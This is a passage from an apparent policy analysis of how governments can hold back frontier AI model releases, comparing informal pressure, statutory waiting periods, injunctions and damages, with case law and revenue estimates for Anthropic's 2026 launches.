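| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export law | About 90 minutes, three days after Fable 5's launch | None from the government | Possible on narrow grounds | When officials agreed, after 19 days |
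| GPT-5.6 | Probably fear of regulation, perhaps future contracts | Before the public launch | General security concerns, no criteria | Difficult | When officials agreed, 13 days into the preview |
| Partner lists | Unclear, perhaps future contracts or fear of regulation | Before a partner gets access | None | Difficult | No announced end |
| Florida's lawsuit | Consumer law and public nuisance | No known order two months after the motion | Yes, in court filings | Required before any order | Set by the court |
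| Access right with a 30-day wait | Statute | Automatic | In the statute | Available to both sides | Day 30, unless a court extends it |

Court review of a request is difficult but possible. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and asked for his cooperation. Police officers followed up to see what he had done. The commission argued that it was only giving advice, but the US Supreme Court ruled that this was unconstitutional censorship because recipients could not treat the notices as optional. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the court confirmed that officials may try to persuade companies to suppress speech but may not coerce them into it.

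A developer could rely on those cases only if a court accepted that releasing a model is speech. It would also have to prove that officials had threatened it, and a phone call from a cabinet member may leave little evidence of a threat. The developer may not want to sue a government whose goodwill it needs. A customer denied access might be more willing to sue, but would have to show that the government caused the refusal, rather than the developer's own caution. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), plaintiffs who said that officials had pressed social media companies to remove their posts failed on a similar point.

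### Does pressure work faster than a right?

The GPT-5.6 case is the best evidence that informal pressure works faster than legal enforcement. OpenAI restricted the launch two days after Altman spoke with Lutnick, whereas Florida needed more than three months just to establish which court would hear its claim. If a European developer refused access, the European Commission would probably need several weeks to request a withdrawal, even if it moved quickly.

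The Fable 5 case was even quicker, but it doesn't support the same conclusion, because its speed came from a legal power. The June directive was a formal order that Anthropic treated as legally binding. Congress could give a safety authority an equally fast emergency power and require it to explain each use.

Pressure is also slower than a duty to wait, which applies even if no official notices the launch or calls the company. If a 30-day wait had applied to Fable 5 and examiners had received the model on 25 May, Anthropic could not have released it before 24 June. The reported weakness came to light by 12 June, so the government could have raised it before the public had access. However, whoever found the weakness may have needed the public version to find it. In that case, a waiting period would not have helped, and the government would still have needed a way to act after release.

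Clearly worded contract rights can also be enforced quickly. The owner of Native Khan got an injunction three days after applying, and the White House took about as long to obtain OpenAI's cooperation. A phone call is faster than most lawsuits, but not necessarily faster than enforcing a well-drafted ban on release.

### Does it depend on the government's wishes?

Informal pressure depends on officials choosing to use it, and US officials changed their position several times in 2026. The White House asked OpenAI for a delay less than four weeks after the president had said preclearance would not be mandatory. Later in the year, the US government asked developers to withhold models from UK AISI, then reversed its position. Developers could not have predicted either request from a published rule.

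Enforcing a legal right can also depend on what officials want, since CAISI could not sue without the Justice Department. But most companies obey a clear statutory waiting period without being sued, whereas an informal hold ends as soon as the officials behind it lose interest.

Whether a developer complies with a request also depends on who makes it. UK AISI could not have relied on a threat like the one OpenAI faced, because Britain doesn't control US exports. American officials would have just as little influence over a Chinese lab that wanted to publish its model's weights and had no American customers. A contract would at least give UK AISI terms it could enforce against a developer that had signed it.

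Pressure has some limits. Both federal holds ended within three weeks, after Anthropic built a new safeguard in one case and CAISI completed tests in the other. Officials also had reasons not to keep popular American products offline for long. Perez considers the staged return of Anthropic's models better practice than most existing law. He surveyed 40 instruments on AI governance and found that only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specified when it could resume.

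But the developers could not rely on those limits. Altman could only hope for a launch in a couple of weeks, and on 12 June Anthropic could not tell its customers when Fable 5 would return. A bank that used the model for fraud checks would not have known whether to wait a weekend or switch to another supplier.

Without published reasons, outsiders also can't distinguish a safety decision from a political one. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department when the directive arrived, and Judge Lin later found unlawful retaliation in that dispute. No public evidence establishes that the June directive had the same motive. A published threshold and a written technical finding would have made it much easier to check whether it did.

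### Anthropic's call for a statutory process

In its June statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the directive had not met that standard. Anthropic benefits from any process that makes it harder to withdraw its products. But the government would also benefit from such a process, because a developer that receives a precise description of a flaw can start fixing it immediately.

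Such a process can move quickly in an emergency. Anthropic's legislative proposal includes the option of an immediate order that lapses unless a court upholds it. A statute could also require officials to send the developer their unclassified evidence within two days. With a 14-day limit on the order, the hold on Fable 5 would have expired on 26 June, five days before the model returned worldwide, unless the government had persuaded a judge that the danger remained.

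## How damages-only and injunctive backing change a developer's decision

A developer considering an early launch has to guess whether anyone will respond, how soon, and whether they can stop the release or only demand money. For a large company, the extra sales from launching early can far exceed the penalties in most current proposals. At Anthropic's 2026 revenue, skipping a 45-day wait could bring in roughly $830 million, while a penalty of $1 million a day would cost $45 million.

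### Taking at a price or by consent

Lawyers and economists often analyse this choice using terms from Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy another person's entitlement if he pays a price the state sets. Under a property rule, he needs the holder's consent, and the holder can ask any price or refuse. For example, a property rule lets a homeowner refuse to sell her garden to a neighbour, but a liability rule lets the government buy it compulsorily for a road.

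An access right backed only by damages works like a liability rule, because the developer can launch early and pay the damages. Injunctive backing makes the right work like a property rule, so the developer needs the institute's consent to launch early.

Calabresi and Melamed favoured liability rules where bargaining is too difficult. In their example, a town would pay $10 million for a park on land that its 1,000 owners value at $8 million in total. A sale would benefit everyone, but it may fail if enough owners hold out for a larger share of the $2 million difference. If the state sets the price, nobody can hold out, but the state may underpay an owner who is unusually attached to his land.

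Kaplow and Shavell (1996) went further in *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules*, arguing that liability rules are better for controlling some harms to outsiders, such as pollution, even when a court knows little about the size of the harm. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a day on average, and a court charges every such factory $100. A factory that can clean its smoke for $60 will do so, while one that would need $180 will pay the $100. A ban would force the second factory to spend $180 to prevent $100 of harm. The court needs to know only the average harm, because each factory knows its own costs.

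Smith (2004) explains in *Property and Property Rules* that the argument assumes the court's estimate isn't systematically too high or too low, and that the harm doesn't rise with the benefit to the person causing it. Neither assumption is safe for an access right. Contract damages leave out nearly all of the risk to the public, so they make an early launch far too cheap. And a model that can work alone on difficult software for a day is both more valuable to customers and more useful to criminals than a less capable one. The developers most willing to pay damages for an early launch may therefore have the most dangerous models.

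Smith's own objection is that a court may have no meaningful average to use. Insurers can estimate the cost of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, but nobody knows which past events to average for a model more capable than any before it. This is a good reason to require consent for a frontier release, but a weaker one for a small update to a model people have used for a year, because officials have some record of the harm that model does.

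### Efficient breach

Some economists defend damages-only backing with the idea of efficient breach, which means breaking a contract when doing so leaves no one worse off. Suppose a joiner has promised to fit a café's counter this week for $4,000. A hotel with a burst pipe then offers him $7,000 for the same week. The café can hire another joiner for $5,000, so he breaks his promise and pays the café the $1,000 difference. He still earns $2,000 more, the hotel gets its repairs, and the café gets its counter for the original price.

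This works only if the damages cover the whole loss. If the joiner owed the café just $10, he might leave for a job paying $4,500. He would gain $490 and the café would lose $990. An institute that can recover only nominal damages is in the café's position. An early launch also puts people outside the contract at risk.

An early launch could still be efficient, for instance if hospitals urgently needed the model to repair their software. In theory, injunctive backing would allow this, because the developer could pay the institute for its consent. But a public safety body shouldn't sell a protection meant to benefit others. An access right is better suited to Calabresi and Melamed's third category, entitlements that the holder may not sell, which would let the institute shorten its tests for a safety reason but not for money.

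### The decision rule

A developer that cared only about money would launch early if:

g × n > p × F

Here g is the developer's extra profit from each day on sale, n is the number of waiting days it skips, p is the chance it will have to pay, and F is the amount. With the earlier figures of $2 million a day for 27 days, the gain is $54 million. The developer would be deterred if it were certain to pay $60 million, but not if the chance of paying were 50%, because the expected payment would then be $30 million.

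A court order reduces what a developer gains by launching without giving the regulator access. If the order comes before the launch, the developer gains nothing. If it takes a hosted model offline after the launch, the developer keeps the profit earned until then. If the model is open-weight, an order issued after the upload removes little of the gain.

The developer's gain from launching early also depends on when it can release the model again. Suppose it must wait 45 days but launches on day 4 and has to withdraw the model ten days later. If the waiting period kept running during those ten days, the developer can return on day 45, having gained ten days of sales. If the period paused while the model was on sale, the developer can't return until day 55, so it loses about as much later as it gained earlier. A statute or contract can therefore remove most of the profit from a short unlawful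 launch by pausing the waiting period while the model is on sale.

### What 45 days are worth

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion from July to September 2026, or about $185 million a day (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If a new model added 10%, or $18.5 million a day, skipping the 45-day wait in Senator Warner's bill would bring in about $830 million.

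The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual turnover. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026 and nearly $17 billion in the third quarter (Kitson 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*). If the fourth quarter matches the third, its revenue for the year will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion.

The table treats revenue as if it were all profit and assumes that each payment or order is certain.

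| Consequence of launching 45 days early | Payment | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal damages | Almost nothing | Gain of $830 million |
| Penalty of $1 million a day | $45 million | Gain of $785 million |
| Fine of 3% of 2026 turnover | $1.5 billion | Loss of $680 million |
| Order before the launch | None | Zero |
| Order three days after a hosted launch | None | Gain of $55 million |
| Order two weeks after a hosted launch | None | Gain of $260 million |

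The $1 million daily penalty, which is the minimum in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would equal only about 5% of the extra revenue. The 3% fine would deter the developer only if it put the chance of receiving the maximum fine above about 55% ($830 million divided by $1.5 billion). If it expected a fine of half the maximum, launching early would be profitable even if the fine were certain.

The choice of year can matter even more. The EU AI Act bases the maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If every quarter of that year had been the same, a fine based on the year's revenue could not exceed about $170 million, a fifth of the gain. A fine based on revenue during the violation would be much harder for a fast-growing company to ignore.

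A legislature could also set the daily penalty as a share of the developer's daily revenue. The penalty deters an early launch if this share, multiplied by the chance of paying, exceeds the percentage that the new model adds to revenue. If the model adds 10% to revenue and the developer has a 50% chance of paying, the penalty must exceed 20% of daily revenue, which for Anthropic is $37 million a day.

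### Revenue, profit and rivals

These figures probably overstate the gain in one respect, because they count revenue rather than profit. Nolan reports that Anthropic's operating margin was 15% after the company excluded stock-based pay and charges for an employee donation programme. At that margin, $830 million of revenue yields about $125 million of profit. An 8% chance of the full 3% fine would then be enough to deter an early launch, but the $45 million penalty would still be too small.

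The average margin understates the developer's gain from launching, because by launch day it has already paid to train the model, and it pays its researchers whether it launches or not. The main extra cost is the computing power needed to serve customers. If half the extra revenue were profit, the gain would be $415 million and the break-even chance about 28%.

A delay also only postpones some sales. A company that would have bought a one-year subscription on the first day may buy it 45 days later, so the developer loses little. New models can even reduce revenue. According to Nolan, Anthropic said that price cuts on new versions, together with contractual discounts, took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

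Competition can make waiting much more expensive. If a rival used the 45 days to win customers worth 1% of Anthropic's revenue, and kept them for a year, Anthropic would lose about $675 million more in sales. A wait that applies to every developer reduces this risk, though a rival whose model has already finished its wait could still launch first.

A 45-day head start could therefore be worth from about $100 million to more than $1 billion. To set an effective fine, legislators would have to estimate this value, which even the developer doesn't know. A judge doesn't need that estimate to order the developer to wait, which is the main advantage of injunctive backing.

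### Is injunctive backing always stronger?

Injunctive backing has little effect if the regulator is unlikely to use it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) gives the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and expressed concerns about the bank for years but never used its strongest power. The bank collapsed in 2023. An AI institute might hesitate to seek an injunction because ministers want the developer to invest in their country, or because it would have to compensate the developer if the injunction proved wrong. A judge might also refuse to grant one.

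The prospect of an order also does little by itself to deter an early launch, because the developer can make sales until the order takes effect. Suppose the developer expects an 80% chance that a judge will take its hosted model offline after three days and a 20% chance that nobody will stop it. On the revenue figures above, its expected gain is about $210 million. Adding a certain payment of $250 million for any early launch would make the attempt unprofitable. Without any prospect of an order, the payment would have to exceed $830 million, so a moderate payment and a likely order can together deter a launch that neither would deter alone.

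In a contract, the developer must also agree to the remedy. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a laboratory facing an expensive stop can withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. A developer that would refuse to let a court delay its launch might accept liquidated damages of $5 million for each lost day, or $225 million for 45 days. That would deter early launches worth less than $225 million. If five developers signed on those terms and only one would accept injunctive backing, the institute might do better with the five weaker contracts. But they would do little to deter early launches of the most valuable models, which may also be the most dangerous.

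Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops should take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed. A developer would then worry less about having to wait while its rivals launched.

A payment can deter a developer as effectively as an order if it is large enough and the developer is certain to have to pay it. For this reason, Smith counts damages set far above the owner's loss as a kind of property rule. He cites a 1997 Wisconsin case in which a company moved a mobile home across a couple's land after they had refused all its offers. The couple suffered only nominal damage, but the court upheld $100,000 in punitive damages, which is more than most companies would pay for a short cut.

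A deposit like the one suggested earlier for companies without a British office would make payment almost certain, but here it would have to exceed $830 million. A court might refuse to enforce so large a sum in a contract, so it would be safer to require the deposit by statute.

A fine is a weaker deterrent for a company that can't pay it. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan, so it could pay a $1.5 billion fine. A start-up with $50 million has little more to lose from a $1.5 billion fine than from a $50 million one. An order would be more effective against the start-up if its directors could be punished for disobeying it.

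### When a regulator delays too much

The power to hold a release is also valuable to officials. At $18.5 million a day, ending a hold a week early would be worth about $130 million to Anthropic. In return, an official with no remaining safety concerns might ask the company to discount its government contracts or stop criticising the administration. The landowners in Calabresi and Melamed's example could similarly demand a share of the park's value. If the United States, Britain and the EU could each hold up a worldwide release, the developer might have to satisfy three sets of demands.

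Officials may also delay a safe model without any improper motive. They will probably be blamed if they clear a model and criminals use it to shut down a hospital, but if they hold a harmless model for an extra month, the people who would have benefited may never find out.

Delay can be costly for a developer. Anthropic earned about $127 million a day in the second quarter of 2026. If Fable 5 would have added 10% to that, its 19 days offline in June cost the company about $240 million. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned investors that government actions and attitudes could cause lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation. Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show how large the loss would be. Delay can also harm customers. For example,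 a power company waiting for a model to find flaws in its control software stays exposed to attack.

An examination is worth the wait if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. Suppose a 45-day wait costs the developer and its customers $1 billion in total, and a serious flaw would cause $50 billion of damage. The wait is then worthwhile if examiners find such a flaw, and the developer fixes it, in more than one release out of 50. Nobody can estimate that rate reliably yet, but it is probably much higher for a major new model than for a minor update, so applying the same wait to both would be wasteful.

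### Limiting the cost of delay

The simplest protection for developers is a short, fixed examination period. The EU Code's norm for most evaluations is 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days. On the same revenue figures, that wait would cost Anthropic about $520 million, compared with $830 million for 45 days. The cost falls further if the examination overlaps with the developer's own preparations. If a developer submits a near-final model 30 days before it would be ready to launch, a 45-day wait delays the launch by only 15 days and costs about $280 million in sales.

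Deemed clearance, the rule for US mergers, would let the developer release the model if the authority had not objected by the deadline. But an overworked authority might file a weak objection just before the deadline to gain time. To discourage this, the statute could require the authority to provide written evidence of a specific danger and give the court ten days to decide whether to extend the hold.

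Rosenbacke and colleagues propose similar limits for a supervisor with the power to stop a laboratory's work. The rules would specify what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts, and would give the laboratory a fast appeal. Only an independent body could extend a short emergency stop. The supervisor would also have to record its decisions not to act, and those decisions would be reviewed. This would help counter the opposite danger under deemed clearance, that busy officials let a dangerous model through by default.

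A statute could stop officials from using a hold as bargaining power by forbidding them to end it in exchange for anything unrelated to the danger they identified. For example, they could ask for a stronger filter against cyberattacks but not for a lower price. Officials should also make every request in writing.

Compensation is harder to design. Calabresi and Melamed describe a rule that lets a neighbour stop a factory's pollution if he compensates the factory, though they say courts seldom use it. A similar rule could let the authority hold a model beyond the fixed period, but make the government pay the developer for the extra days if a court later found that officials had no reasonable grounds. At $18.5 million a day, an unjustified extra month would cost the government about $555 million.

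Such a large bill might also discourage officials from extending a hold on a model that really was dangerous. In *Economic Analysis of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) explain that a duty to compensate owners for compulsory purchase can restrain overzealous officials, but can also lead to too little public action, because the authorities don't directly receive the benefits. A cap of perhaps $2 million a day would reduce that risk. If the money came from general government funds, one mistake wouldn't use up the institute's testing budget, but officials would have less reason to be careful.

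Compensation should depend on the evidence officials had at the time, not on whether the model later proved safe, because a threshold low enough to catch most dangerous models will also catch some harmless ones. The government also shouldn't pay for the standard waiting period, which every developer would have to observe.

### Which backing suits which release

A regulator will often want both a payment and a court order, but which matters more depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model, how quickly harm could occur, and whether the developer can pay.

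| Release and risk | Most suitable backing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model whose harms build up slowly | Daily penalty based on revenue, with a withdrawal order in reserve | The developer can still withdraw the model before most of the harm occurs |
| Hosted model that could cause serious harm within days | Order before launch, plus a large payment for any early release | An order after launch may come too late |
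| Open-weight model with dangerous capabilities | Order before upload, with advance notice to the regulator | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Minor update to a model that examiners have already tested | Modest liquidated damages | A court-ordered delay would probably cost more than the harm it prevented |
| Model from a developer with few assets | Order before launch, enforceable against directors | The developer couldn't pay a large fine |
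| Model from a developer that refuses injunctive backing in a contract | High liquidated damages, ideally with a deposit | A weaker contract is better than none, until a statute applies |
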